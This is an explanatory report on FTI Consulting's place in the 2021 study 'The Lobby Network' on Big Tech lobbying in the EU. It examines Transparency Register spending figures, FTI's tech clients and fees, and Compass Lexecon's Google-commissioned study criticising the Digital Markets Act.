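# FTI Consulting in "The Lobby Network", the 2021 report on Big Tech lobbying in the EU

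## What is "The Lobby Network", and how did it count tech lobbying?

*The Lobby Network: Big Tech's Web of Influence in the EU*, by Max Bank, Felix Duffy, Verena Leyendecker and Margarida Silva, is a study of who lobbies the EU institutions for the technology industry and how much they spend. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published it in August 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, investigates corporate lobbying of the EU and campaigns against it. LobbyControl, a non-profit in Cologne, does similar work on Germany and the EU and is funded by membership fees and donations from individuals and foundations. Bank was LobbyControl's spokesman on the study, and Silva was a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory. Leyendecker spoke for LobbyControl when the groups updated the figures two years later.

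Both groups have a stake in the subject. The study ends with demands, including a stronger lobby register, limits on meetings with industry when the balance is too uneven, a ban on advertising based on surveillance of users, and new legal tools for breaking up the largest tech companies. Both groups also lobby, and both are in the EU's lobby register. In Germany's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026), LobbyControl declared spending between €410,001 and €420,000 on interest representation in 2025. These interests are a reason to check the groups' arithmetic, most of which is correct.

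*The Lobby Network* lists FTI Consulting among the lobby consultancies that the largest tech firms hired. FTI is a US-listed advisory firm whose work includes corporate restructuring, litigation and economics. Its Brussels lobbying office has more than 100 consultants, out of 8,100 staff worldwide, according to BestinBrussels' profile *FTI Consulting* (2026).

### The two draft laws

"The Lobby Network" came out in August 2021, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were debating two laws on digital platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the laws in December 2020.

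The proposed Digital Markets Act (DMA) would set rules for "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses cannot easily reach customers without them. A gatekeeper could no longer merge the personal data it collects across its services or favor its own products in search results. It would also have to let competing services work with its operating system, hardware or software. The proposed Digital Services Act (DSA) would update platforms' duties over illegal content and add audits and transparency rules for targeted advertising and for recommender systems, the algorithms that rank what each user sees. Both proposals have since become law.

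### The register behind the figures

Nearly all the money figures come from the Transparency Register, the EU's public database where lobbying organisations declare their spending, staff and clients. The Parliament and the Commission set it up in 2011, and the Council joined in 2021. Registration is voluntary, but lobbyists must register to do certain things, such as meet a commissioner or get an access pass to the Parliament.

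The European Court of Auditors examined the register in a 2024 report covering 2019 to 2022. It described a small secretariat, with the equivalent of ten full-time staff overseeing more than 12,000 registrants. Because the register is not backed by legislation, the secretariat cannot fine anyone, and its main penalty is to remove an organisation from the register. The auditors found duplicate registrations, inconsistent or incomplete financial data, and mandatory fields left blank.

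Companies generally declare their lobbying spending as a band, such as €100,000 to €199,999, rather than an exact sum. Anyone calculating a total must therefore decide which point in the band to use.

### How the authors built their sample

Bank and colleagues began by filtering the register on 12 April 2021 for companies and groups with an interest in "digital economy and society", which returned 1,277 organisations. They repeated the search on 20 May and 15 June to catch new registrations and more recent spending figures.

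A list made that way is too wide, since banks and carmakers can also declare an interest in digital policy. "The Lobby Network" includes only companies that provide digital technology or services, meaning hardware, software, telecommunications or information services. Its test, a "business model based on digital goods or services", comes from a 2017 paper by Rumana Bukht and Richard Heeks on measuring the digital economy. The report excludes consultancies, banks, investment firms and holding companies unless they have a special focus on the digital economy, as Accenture does. It also excludes publishers, broadcasters and postal companies.

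Then they added companies that the filter might have missed. They checked the list against Forbes magazine's top 100 digital companies and the members of two international trade associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, and added any that had a register entry. They also added the members of five European associations, including DigitalEurope, whether or not those members were in the register. A few companies, such as Bayer and Bosch, were added at this stage because of their interest in the European digital market.

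This produced a list of 612 companies, groups and business associations, but the spending total covers fewer. Bank and colleagues left out the spending of 69 companies that work mainly in other sectors, though they still counted them in the 612. There were also no spending figures for 84 companies without a register entry and 18 organisations whose entries listed no spending. The total therefore covers between 441 and 510 organisations, depending on how much these groups overlap.

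"The Lobby Network" excludes most consultancies, so its total almost certainly leaves out FTI's own declared lobbying income. The total does include the fees that tech companies paid to consultancies, because the report treats them as part of the client's lobbying budget. Adding the consultancies' income would count the same money twice.

"The Lobby Network" used the lower end of each declared band, except for the lowest band, €0 to €9,999, where the lower end would have been zero and it used the midpoint. This exception hardly affects the result, since it would have added only about €3 million even if all 612 organisations had been in that band. It probably explains why the smallest lobbying budget in the study is €5,000, a figure that organisations need not have declared themselves.

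### What they found

"The Lobby Network" reports that the digital industry spends over €97 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions and employs 1,452 lobbyists. The 1,452 seems to be a count of people, many of whom lobby for only part of their time. Bank and colleagues say the ten largest spenders have more than 140 lobbyists, but the full-time equivalents they list for those companies add up to 87.

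Most of the companies are small players, and three quarters declare less than €200,000 in lobbying spending. One in five has its head office in the United States, 14 per cent in Germany, 10 per cent in the United Kingdom, 8 per cent in France and under 1 per cent in China or Hong Kong. The real American share is higher because companies such as Amazon and Facebook registered through subsidiaries in Luxembourg and Ireland.

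The ten largest spenders are Google (€5.75 million), Facebook (€5.5 million), Microsoft (€5.25 million), Apple (€3.5 million), Huawei (€3 million), Amazon (€2.75 million), and IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone at €1.75 million each. In millions of euros:

5.75 + 5.5 + 5.25 + 3.5 + 3 + 2.75 + (4 × 1.75) = 32.75

The figures for the top ten add up to €32.75 million, which matches the total in the study. The introduction gives Facebook €5.55 million and the ranking gives it €5.5 million, but only the lower figure produces that total. "The Lobby Network" describes the top ten's share as "almost a third" of all tech lobbying, but it is slightly more than a third, at 33.8 per cent of €97 million.

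"The Lobby Network" also counted meetings with the Commission's top level (commissioners, their private offices and directors-general), using the records that the Commission publishes. It found 271 meetings on the DSA, the DMA and related subjects such as platform regulation since the new Commission took office in late 2019. Companies had 132 of them and trade associations 70, together about three quarters of the total. Non-governmental organisations, consumer groups and trade unions together had 52. The data do not include meetings with more junior officials, who do much of the drafting.

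"Industry" in that count includes more than Big Tech. Google had the most meetings, nine, and Facebook had seven, as many as BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations. But the fifteen organisations with the most meetings also include Schibsted, a Nordic media group, with six, and the European Magazine Media Association, with four. "The Lobby Network" itself says that media and publishing companies were among those asking for strong rules on the platforms. The 202 meetings are therefore good evidence that business had far more access than civil society, but weaker evidence of how much of that access went to opponents of the two laws.

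### Is tech the biggest lobbying sector?

Bank and colleagues call tech the biggest lobbying sector in the EU by spending, ahead of pharmaceuticals, fossil fuels, finance and chemicals. Corporate Europe Observatory went further in its press release, *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high*, writing that the industry's nearly €100 million "dwarfs all other lobby spending by the private sector". Silva and Bank repeated the line a few days later in Social Europe, in *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* (2021).

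"The Lobby Network" did not count any other sector the way it counted tech. It compared industries by their ten largest spenders: €32.75 million for tech, €17.75 million for chemicals, €12 million for finance and €9.85 million for cars. It gives no figure for pharmaceuticals or fossil fuels.

The comparison does support the claim that the biggest tech companies spend far more on lobbying than the biggest companies in those three industries. Other data in the study also support this. In June 2021, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were the three highest-spending companies in any industry on LobbyFacts, a website where the two groups republish register data. Apple came sixth, after Bayer and Shell, and Amazon came fifteenth.

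Extending the comparison to whole sectors is much less secure, because a top ten of companies leaves out trade associations, where some industries spend much of their lobbying money. The largest tech association in 2021, DigitalEurope, declared €1.25 million. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a later study by the same two groups, lists declared spending of €12.29 million for CEFIC, the chemical industry's association, and describes it as having long been the highest declared spender at EU level. One association of that size could close most of the gap between the chemical top ten and the tech top ten.

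The 2026 study allows a rough test of the claim about whole sectors, since it counts companies and associations together, though only those that declare €1 million or more. Tech still spends the most, at €73 million, followed by finance at €66.75 million, energy at €52 million, and chemicals and agribusiness at €46.5 million. Tech's lead over finance is therefore about 9 per cent, whereas in the 2021 top tens it was nearly three to one. LobbyControl reports that tech budgets grew by €26.74 million between 2020 and 2026, more than those of any other sector, so for the same organisations tech's lead over finance was even smaller in 2020, if there was one. The claim may have been true in 2021, but "The Lobby Network" does not establish it.

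### How far to trust the total

"The Lobby Network" acknowledges weaknesses in its data. Companies declare their own figures, and hardly anyone checks them. The figures often leave out lobbying of national governments on EU matters, and some are one or two years old because registrants update their entries only once a year. Bank and colleagues still consider the register the best data available and think its quality has been improving.

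"The Lobby Network" describes its total as a conservative estimate. This is true of how it handles spending bands, since it counts a company that declared €100,000 to €199,999 as spending €100,000. Other parts of the method can push the total up. The report counts a company's whole declared lobbying budget, regardless of how much went on digital policy, and it may count a membership fee twice, once in the company's budget and again in its trade association's.

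An unchecked register can evidently overstate lobbying as well as understate it. LobbyControl reports that in 2025 the two groups complained to the secretariat about corporate entries that looked wrong to them, and changes worth €47.7 million followed. Only €2.45 million of that was additions, while €23.1 million was reductions and €22.2 million was entries that disappeared from the register. These figures don't measure the average error, because the groups had picked out suspicious entries. For the 2021 study, the risk of error is probably lowest among the top ten, which are all well-known companies with an obvious interest in EU law, and higher among the many smaller spenders.

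### The count since 2021

The two groups have repeated the exercise every two years.

| Year of count | Organisations | Declared spending per year | Ten largest spenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 612 | over €97 million | €32.75 million |
| 2023 | 651 | over €113 million | €40 million |
| 2025 | 733 | €151 million | €49 million |

The 2023 figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), and the groups used the same rule for the bands as before. The 2025 total and the 55.6 per cent rise over four years come from Stieffatre's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), and the number of organisations for 2025 comes from TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025).

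Some of that rise reflects a larger sample. The whole register has also grown, to 17,269 organisations in Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear*. If a company lobbied in 2021 but registered only later, its spending would look new. Dividing the totals by the number of organisations does not correct for this, because many of the 612 organisations counted in 2021 have no spending figure.

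Individual companies' declarations allow a more reliable comparison. According to Kroet (2025), *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, declared spending by Facebook, now Meta, rose from €5.5 million in the 2021 count to €10 million in the 2025 one. Apple's rose from €3.5 million to €7 million, and Microsoft's from €5.25 million to €7 million. The two top-ten lists differ slightly because the 2025 list includes DigitalEurope, a trade association, while "The Lobby Network" limited its 2021 ranking to companies.

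The 2026 study's figure of €73 million for tech is not comparable with the other totals, because it covers only 23 companies and associations, each declaring at least €1 million as of 11 May 2026. Much of the other totals comes from hundreds of smaller organisations. Applying the same cut-off to the 2021 study's rankings leaves fourteen companies and associations (the top ten, then Telefónica, Orange, Cisco and DigitalEurope), which together declared €38 million, well under half of the €97 million total. The declared budgets of the 23 organisations in the 2026 study had risen by 57.8 per cent since 2020, but placing €73 million after €151 million would suggest that tech lobbying had halved within a year.

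## Where does FTI Consulting stand among the consultancies working for tech companies?

FTI is one of the largest lobby consultancies in Brussels, but its rank among those working for tech companies is unknown. "The Lobby Network" has only a short passage on consultancies, which mentions FTI once, as an example. FTI's company accounts and a later register entry suggest that it is a large general firm that earned a fairly small part of its lobbying income from the biggest tech companies, at least in 2023.

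### The passage on consultancies

Bank and colleagues count 98 lobby consultancies with a Brussels office, 14 of which worked for the ten highest-spending digital companies. Of those ten, Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Qualcomm hired the most consultancies in 2019 and 2020. The consultancies they hired "included Fleishman-Hillard, EU-Strategy, and FTI Consulting".

The passage has nothing else on FTI. It does not state how much any tech company paid FTI, identify which of the six hired it, or rank consultancies by size. The figures also don't show by elimination that Google hired FTI. Google hired 12 consultancies and only 14 worked for the top ten, but Google's 12 may include firms that are not among the 98.

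The 98 consultancies include only firms that had an office in Brussels and had met the Commission. Bank and colleagues explain in a footnote that they wanted a sample of the most relevant firms, and that they may have excluded some that sell lobbying services but do not lobby the Commission's top level themselves.

That group could be large, because a consultancy can write a client's position paper, advise it on whom to see and prepare it for the meeting without appearing in the Commission's records if the client goes alone. The filter could also miss firms that lobby only the Parliament or junior officials, or that work on EU law from London or Paris. So more than 14 consultancies probably worked for the top ten.

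Consultancies had only 6 of the 271 top-level meetings that Bank and colleagues counted on the two draft laws and related subjects. GPlus, whose clients included Qualcomm and the travel platform Booking.com, had the most meetings of any consultancy.

FTI met the Commission often enough to pass the filter, but apparently not about these laws. LobbyFacts' *FTI Consulting Belgium*, a copy of the firm's register data from April 2024, lists 12 top-level meetings between December 2019 and August 2021. Their subjects include payments, insurance, cancer and low-carbon aluminium, and none of the descriptions mentions the DSA, the DMA or platforms. The closest is a December 2020 meeting with Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, about "EDAP", presumably the European Democracy Action Plan, which dealt partly with online disinformation. FTI may still have advised clients on the two laws, as such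 work would not appear in the meeting records.

### What the tech companies paid

"The Lobby Network" gives consultancy fees for three companies. Google spent €1.28 million, or 22 per cent of its lobbying budget, on its 12 consultancies, an average of about €107,000 per firm. Apple and Qualcomm spent €1.3 million each, which was 37 per cent of Apple's lobbying budget and nearly 75 per cent of Qualcomm's.

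Bank and colleagues rank Google first, with Apple and Qualcomm tied for second. This order matches the number of firms each company hired but not the amounts spent, since Google's €1.28 million is less than the €1.3 million listed for each of the other two. The gap is too small to matter, and if €1.3 million is a rounded figure, Apple and Qualcomm could each have spent slightly less than Google.

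Qualcomm spends three quarters of its lobbying budget on consultancies. Because consultancy staff do much of its lobbying, a count of its own lobbyists will understate its presence in Brussels.

### Why "top-spending consultancy" is misleading

A tech company declares what it spends on lobbying, while a consultancy mainly declares what its clients pay it. LobbyFacts lists both figures under "lobbying costs", and Bank and colleagues write of Flint Europe's "total lobby budget" when they compare it with the firm's contracts. From these labels, a reader could easily conclude that a consultancy with a high figure spends a lot of its own money on lobbying, when it actually has a lot of paying clients.

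FTI's entry shows where such a figure comes from. LobbyFacts gives its "lobbying costs" for 2023 as €8.18 million and lists 89 clients, each with a fee band. The lower ends of those bands add up to €8.13 million, with the five clients in the lowest band (€0 to €10,000) counted as zero. Counting those five at €10,000 each gives exactly the declared figure:

€8.13 million + (5 × €10,000) = €8.18 million

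So the €8.18 million is evidently a sum of client fees. It is close to the lowest total the bands allow, and the highest is about €13.5 million.

These fees also create the risk of double counting. Amazon, for example, paid FTI between €400,000 and €499,999 in 2023, and that money should appear in both companies' declared figures.

### How large is FTI?

*Spamming the regulator*, a 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory article on economic consultancies, ranks FTI as the third-largest lobby actor in the EU by lobby expenses. If that is right, at most two other consultancies declared more than FTI. But the ranking lists client fees alongside companies' own spending, so it does not show that FTI is the third most powerful interest in Brussels. FTI's clients in 2023 included an oil company, a solar panel maker, card payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges, and they did not all want the same laws.

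FTI had a much higher turnover in Belgium than Fleishman-Hillard in both 2020 and 2023, according to company accounts cited by BestinBrussels (2025), a guide to Brussels public affairs firms. In 2020, FTI's Belgian company had a turnover of €21.0 million, against €11.1 million for Fleishman-Hillard. By 2023, FTI had reached €34.4 million and Fleishman-Hillard, which grew faster, €20.7 million.

Companyweb's *Fti Consulting Belgium(SRL)*, a page in a Belgian business database, gives turnover for the years between as €27.1 million in 2021 and €32.4 million in 2022. FTI's turnover rose by 29 per cent in 2021, the year "The Lobby Network" came out. The accounts do not show how much of that growth came from tech clients.

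Most of the Belgian company's turnover in 2023 came from work that FTI did not declare as lobbying. The client fees in the register for that year equal 24 per cent of turnover, and they would equal only 39 per cent even if every client had paid the top of its band. Companyweb gives the company's main activity as public relations and communication, and FTI describes its Brussels office as a consultancy for both public affairs and corporate communications. Fleishman-Hillard may also earn most of its turnover from work it does not declare as lobbying, in which case the gap between the two firms' lobbying businesses could be wider or narrower than the gap in their turnover.

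FTI is also large by staff numbers, and it grew quickly after 2020. Its BestinBrussels profile listed 75 Brussels consultants in February 2020 and over 130 in May 2023. BestinBrussels' *Leading Mid-to-Large Consultancies 2026/27* (2026) listed over 100. FTI wrote these profiles to attract clients, so it probably counted consultants generously. In its April 2024 register entry, it declared 89 people involved in lobbying, many of them part-time, equivalent to 54.5 full-time posts.

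### FTI's tech clients

The LobbyFacts entry has client lists only for 2023 and the start of 2024. Neither it nor "The Lobby Network" shows which tech companies hired FTI between 2019 and 2021. The 2020 profile in BestinBrussels lists digital services, technology hardware and telecoms among FTI's sectors, so FTI was at least offering its services to tech companies at the time.

Amazon, Google and Meta (formerly Facebook), three of the six companies named in "The Lobby Network", were FTI clients in 2023. The other three, Apple, Microsoft and Qualcomm, were not listed as clients. FTI also worked for TikTok and for Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent as Google.

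| Client in 2023 | Fees paid to FTI | Main subjects declared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | €400,000 to €499,999 | AI Act, product safety, liability rules, platform work, EU-US data transfers |
| TikTok | €400,000 to €499,999 | AI Act, DSA, DMA, data protection |
| Google | €200,000 to €299,999 | Renewable energy, energy efficiency, repair of goods, codes on disinformation and hate speech |
| Waymo | €100,000 to €199,999 | AI Act, AI liability, Data Act, vehicle approval |
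| Meta | €25,000 to €49,999 | DSA, AI Act, child sexual abuse material |

FTI's largest client that year was Mastercard, which paid between €700,000 and €799,999. The chemicals company Chemours and the fertiliser maker Yara each paid an amount in the same band as Amazon.

"The Lobby Network" describes two other consultancies, Flint Europe and Afore Consulting, as much more dependent on Big Tech. Bank and colleagues found that each worked for four of the five largest US platforms (Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft), but do not say which four. These contracts made up half of Flint Europe's declared figure and about a quarter of Afore's.

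The same calculation for FTI in 2023 gives a much lower share. Taking the lower end of each fee band, Amazon, Google and Meta paid FTI €625,000, or about 8 per cent of its declared client income. The share cannot have been much above 10 per cent, wherever the true fees fell within the bands. Including Waymo and TikTok raises the lower-end figure to €1.125 million, or 14 per cent.

The figures cover different years, and FTI may have depended more on these companies in 2019 and 2020. The percentages also don't show how much money was involved. Half of a small consultancy's income could be less than 8 per cent of FTI's, and "The Lobby Network" does not give the totals for Flint Europe or Afore. Still, the comparison suggests that losing Big Tech's business would have hurt Flint Europe far more than it would have hurt FTI.

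### Work on the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, had been proposed only a few months before "The Lobby Network" appeared. By 2023, when the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text, the Act had become a substantial part of FTI's work. For at least 14 of the 89 clients in the LobbyFacts entry, the declared subjects include the AI Act.

The 14 include Amazon, TikTok, Waymo and Meta, as well as companies outside the tech industry such as General Motors, Zurich Insurance and the US health company UnitedHealth. The subjects declared for Google do not include the AI Act, although Google may have lobbied on it directly or through other consultancies. FTI declared one fee band per client and did not divide it by subject, so its earnings from the AI Act cannot be calculated.

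FTI also met Werner Stengg, a member of the private office of Commission Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager, in November 2022 to discuss AI and the data economy, and again in February 2023 to discuss the AI Act. The LobbyFacts entry does not show which client, if any, FTI represented at these meetings.

The client list for early 2024, which does not include fees, adds the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon, Google, Waymo and TikTok are still on it, but Meta is not.

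### Consultancy fees in 2025

The two campaign groups examined consultancy fees again in their October 2025 study. The total had reached about €9 million a year, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. Amazon paid €2.84 million of this and Apple €2.3 million, together more than half. AppleInsider does not break down the remaining €3.9 million or specify how many companies the total covers.

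The article's numbers need some care, since it gives the tech industry's 2023 total as €131 million instead of €113 million.

Apple's consultancy fees rose from €1.3 million in "The Lobby Network" to €2.3 million in 2025. Its whole lobbying budget doubled over the same period, so the share going to consultancies fell slightly. The same comparison isn't possible for the industry as a whole, because "The Lobby Network" gave fees for only three companies. AppleInsider does not name the consultancies that received the €9 million, so FTI's share of it is unknown.

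## What did the report say about FTI's subsidiary Compass Lexecon and the think tanks?

"The Lobby Network" presents Compass Lexecon, FTI's economics consultancy, as a firm that lobbies for Big Tech while passing for a neutral expert. Its main example happened much as the report describes. Google commissioned a Compass Lexecon study criticising the DMA, and one of the study's authors then spoke alongside EU lawmakers at an event that Google supported. But the study disclosed that Google commissioned it, and it is unclear whether Compass Lexecon was really missing from the Transparency Register.

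### What economic consultancies do

The Commission's decisions on large mergers and suspected abuses of a dominant position depend partly on economics, because officials have to predict whether a merger will harm consumers or judge whether a company's conduct already has. The companies hire lawyers to argue the law and economic consultancies to analyse the market. The consultancies' reports go to DG Competition, the Commission's competition department.

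For example, Compass Lexecon advised Google on its purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. Consumer groups and data protection bodies objected that the deal would give Google access to people's health, sleep and location data. Compass Lexecon argued that Fitbit's data were not unique and were of limited value to Google. The Commission approved the merger in December 2020. Compass Lexecon later won an industry award for the case, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's 2023 article on these firms.

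Bank and colleagues object mainly to such firms' work outside these cases. A consultancy that publishes a study of a draft law for a client, or organises a debate on it with officials, helps that client influence legislation. Bank and colleagues therefore want policy-makers to treat the consultancy as the client's representative. They also want the firms to disclose their ties to affected companies, join the register and name the clients who pay for this work.

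### The Compass Lexecon case

Compass Lexecon had worked for Google and Qualcomm, two of the top ten. One of its advisers on Qualcomm was Miguel de la Mano, a former head of unit at DG Competition who joined the firm in 2015. According to his CV, he had also worked on a Qualcomm case at the Commission. Neither "The Lobby Network" nor the 2023 article specifies whether he switched sides within one case, which would be much more serious than working on two cases about the same company.

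In April 2021, Compass Lexecon co-organised a panel on the DMA. De la Mano spoke, along with an official from DG Competition and people from Oxera (another economic consultancy) and the law firm Skadden.

Bank and colleagues write that Compass Lexecon published a study for Google in May 2021 and presented it at a think tank event "the next day", while Corporate Europe Observatory's 2023 article gives June as the publication date. The study's cover is dated May 2021, but Compass Lexecon's *The proposed DMA* (2021), a summary with a link to the full text, went online on 28 June, and the event took place on 29 June. "The next day" is therefore correct if it refers to the online summary, and the study was probably finished in May.

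The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, hosted the event. Its web page for the event, *Digital Markets Act* (2021), lists five speakers, including Valérie Meunier, a Compass Lexecon senior vice president and co-author of the study; Tiemo Wölken, a Socialist member of the European Parliament; and Pedro Rodrigues Duarte. Bank and colleagues call Rodrigues Duarte a member of the Council's working party on competition, but he was its chair, so the event gave Google's consultants better access than "The Lobby Network" suggests.

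The event page says the European Policy Centre held the event "in cooperation with Google", but it gives only Meunier's job title and does not mention that Google had commissioned her study. The study and the online summary both disclose this.

### What the study argued

De la Mano, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *The Digital Markets Act*, argue that the proposal was competition law under another name, with lower standards of proof. They distinguish form-based rules, which ban a type of conduct outright, from effects-based rules, which depend on whether the conduct harms consumers in the particular case. EU competition policy had moved towards the effects-based approach more than a decade earlier, and they saw the DMA as a step back.

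They first object to how the Commission would pick gatekeepers. The proposed thresholds were designed to capture the largest companies, without the Commission first defining a market and checking whether a company dominated it. Compass Lexecon's summary recommends tying gatekeeper status to market power, as EU telecoms rules do.

The second objection is that some of the banned practices can help consumers. The summary gives the example of a company that spends heavily on building a platform and ends up dominating the market. It may need to tie products together, or refuse to work with rival services, to earn back its investment. If the law forbids this, fewer companies may try to build such platforms. The general point is that a market can have several faults at once, and correcting one can make the overall result worse.

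De la Mano and colleagues also expected the fixed obligations to become outdated quickly and to conflict with existing competition law. The summary concedes that antitrust enforcement had sometimes been too slow. They proposed replacing the outright bans with guidelines on harmful practices, backed by stronger powers to investigate whole markets under strict deadlines.

These proposals suited Google, which had told the Commission that it opposed "overly prescriptive obligations". Bank and colleagues answer that the DMA was meant to set general rules of conduct, and that a case-by-case approach would defeat that purpose. Google's commissioning of the study doesn't settle this policy disagreement. *A Missed Opportunity* (Davies, 2022), an academic journal article by Compass Lexecon economists, later repeated part of the study's argument by describing the DMA as competition law.

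De la Mano and colleagues take the number and length of past investigations as a sign that the conduct in question is not necessarily harmful. This inference is weak, because long investigations could equally be a sign of slow enforcement, the problem the DMA was meant to solve.

### The think tank map

The European Policy Centre is one of 14 think tanks and other policy groups that Bank and colleagues map as having close ties to the top ten. The 14 declared a combined lobbying budget of €2.29 million, only part of which was for digital policy. That money came from all their sources of income, so the figure does not measure how much tech companies gave them.

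The map relies on memberships the companies declared and is incomplete. Bank and colleagues write that Google alone has connections to 19 think tanks, five more than the map contains. The map also leaves out the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which lists every top-ten company except Intel as a member or project participant. Six of those nine had not declared the link.

Think tanks had only 4 of the 271 top-level Commission meetings. Bank and colleagues argue that think tanks instead gain influence through publications and events, and cite examples of both.

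- The European Centre for International Political Economy, with Google's sponsorship, estimated that the planned rules would cost the EU economy about €85 billion. The Commission had not yet published its proposals. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, called the report "ridiculous".
- The European Policy Centre's *How will the Digital Markets Act impact SMEs' ability to grow* (2021) announces an online roundtable on 18 May "in partnership with Apple". Two of the groups on the panel, Allied for Startups and ACT, receive money from Apple. Corporate Europe Observatory asked to attend, but the think tank told it that the event was for members only.

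Google evidently valued such work. Its internal lobbying strategy on the two laws, which leaked in October 2020, mentions several think tank publications as key moments.

Bank and colleagues concede that tech funding does not always produce work that favours tech. They call the DMA analysis by Bruegel, an economics think tank, "relatively moderate" and note that it asked for stricter merger controls. They describe a DMA study by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) as "rather balanced", although eight of the top ten have links to the centre. This is a large concession because Bruegel and CERRE are among the four groups on the map with the most links to the top ten.

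"The Lobby Network" also makes a remaining argument, that funding can subtly affect what a think tank publishes over the medium term. This is plausible, but the report gives no example of it happening at Bruegel or CERRE. It has better evidence for its narrower complaint that readers often cannot find out who provides the funding.

### Oxera and the law firms

"The Lobby Network" examines a second economic consultancy, Oxera, which published DMA studies for Amazon and for the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include several of the largest platforms. Shier (2021), an article by an Oxera economist and others, discloses that the association commissioned and funded the CCIA study.

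Oxera also answered the Commission's consultation on the DSA in its own name. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the firm argued in its response against banning practices such as self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own products. The response is stronger evidence of lobbying than a published study, because Oxera was addressing the Commission directly about a planned law. Oxera had no entry of its own in the register, but was listed there as a small client of Afore Consulting.

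"The Lobby Network" contains much less on law firms. Bank and colleagues write about "law and economics firms" as one group, but both of their detailed examples are economic consultancies. They name Cleary Gottlieb once, as a firm that does more than give advice, but do not describe anything it did. Skadden appears only as a participant in the April panel.

### Was Compass Lexecon in the register?

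Bank and colleagues state that Compass Lexecon "is not registered". In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote more cautiously that the register had no information on economic consultancies, but that FTI's entry "potentially" covered Compass Lexecon as a subsidiary.

Sources conflict on Compass Lexecon's legal status in Belgium. The copyright notice in the Google study describes it as "a trading name of FTI Consulting Belgium S.A.", and FTI's register entry also uses the name FTI Consulting Belgium. But Companyweb's *Information about Compass Lexecon (Belgium)* shows a separate company with its own accounts, dating from July 2018. The notice's wording may be out of date.

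If FTI's entry did cover Compass Lexecon, the statement in "The Lobby Network" is misleading. FTI should then have declared the subsidiary's lobbying clients and fees along with its own, and outsiders could not have told which firm did the work. The available client lists start in 2023, so they cannot show whether FTI declared Google's payment for the 2021 study. At least in 2023, the entry can have included only a small part of Compass Lexecon's income, because the subsidiary's Belgian company had a turnover of €38.8 million that year, nearly five times the client fees that FTI declared.

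If FTI's entry did not cover Compass Lexecon's work, it matters whether that work counted as lobbying. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which sets the register's current rules, exempts professionals who represent clients and protect their procedural rights in administrative proceedings, as well as submissions made in such proceedings. It covers research and participation in events when the aim is to influence policy or legislation. The Fitbit work would therefore be exempt, while the DMA study and the European Policy Centre event would probably count.

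However, these rules took effect on 1 July 2021, two days after the event. A 2014 agreement still applied at the time, and the EU institutions replaced it partly to widen the scope of the rules.

Staying out of the voluntary register would not in itself have broken a rule either. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025) lists the activities that now require registration, which include speaking at events on the Parliament's premises but not speaking at a think tank's event.

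Registered consultancies declare their fees for each client, so a full entry for Compass Lexecon would have shown roughly how much Google paid the firm for lobbying. The disclosure in the study only names Google as the client.

### The case for the firms

Companies have a right to be heard in competition proceedings. Because the Commission can block a merger or impose a large fine, it must let a company answer with its own evidence. Under an effects-based approach, much of that evidence will be economic. DG Competition also has its own economists. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 29 of them in early 2023.

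Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the firms abuse this right by submitting too much. It cites an unpublished paper, co-written by a member of DG Competition's economist team, which found that economic firms' submissions in merger cases more than doubled between 2005 and 2020 while their quality fell. Officials must consider every submission, and if they overlook one, the company may challenge the decision in court. Valletti called the practice "a very dirty game". Some of the increase may instead be due to the system's greater reliance on economic evidence.

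In the article, Corporate Europe Observatory also objects to how often people move between competition authorities and private consultancies. Five of Compass Lexecon's 21 Brussels employees had worked for competition authorities, and 13 of DG Competition's 29 economists had worked for private consultancies. The group writes that there is "no suggestion" that the people it names broke the rules, but it objects that the rules allow such moves. De la Mano had been at Compass Lexecon for about six years when the DMA study appeared, so a two- or three-year ban on working for consultancies would not have stopped him from writing it.

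Compass Lexecon has grown quickly in Brussels. According to the 2023 article, its turnover there rose from €13 million in 2018 to €15.5 million in 2021, and its staff from 15.4 to 27.2 full-time equivalents. Companyweb gives a higher turnover for 2021, €17.9 million, and €37.8 million for 2024. The article's 2018 figure is also puzzling, because the Belgian company was less than six months old at the end of that year.

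According to Companyweb, Compass Lexecon's Belgian company had overtaken FTI Consulting Belgium in turnover by 2023. None of these figures separates competition cases from work on new laws, or tech clients from other clients.

### The DMA workshops of 2024

In March 2024, the Commission held public workshops where gatekeepers explained how they were complying with the DMA and others could question them. *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, by Silva, Vranken and Bank, analysed the nearly 4,000 registrations; Silva and Bank had also worked on "The Lobby Network". It found that one in five participants had ties to a gatekeeper without being its employee, and that the share was 26 per cent with the gatekeepers' own staff included. Business users and civil society organisations together made up about 20 per cent.

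Silva and colleagues name FTI among the consultancies that together had 28 lobbyists registered for the workshop on Alphabet, Google's parent company, but do not say how many of the 28 were FTI's. The Commission gave gatekeepers, business users and civil society priority for seats in the room and let consultants take part online.

The article does not name Compass Lexecon. It counts ten economic consultancies with ties to gatekeepers but does not identify them. It bases those ties on the firms' websites and disclosures in their reports, so the Google study could have been enough to include Compass Lexecon if any of its staff registered.

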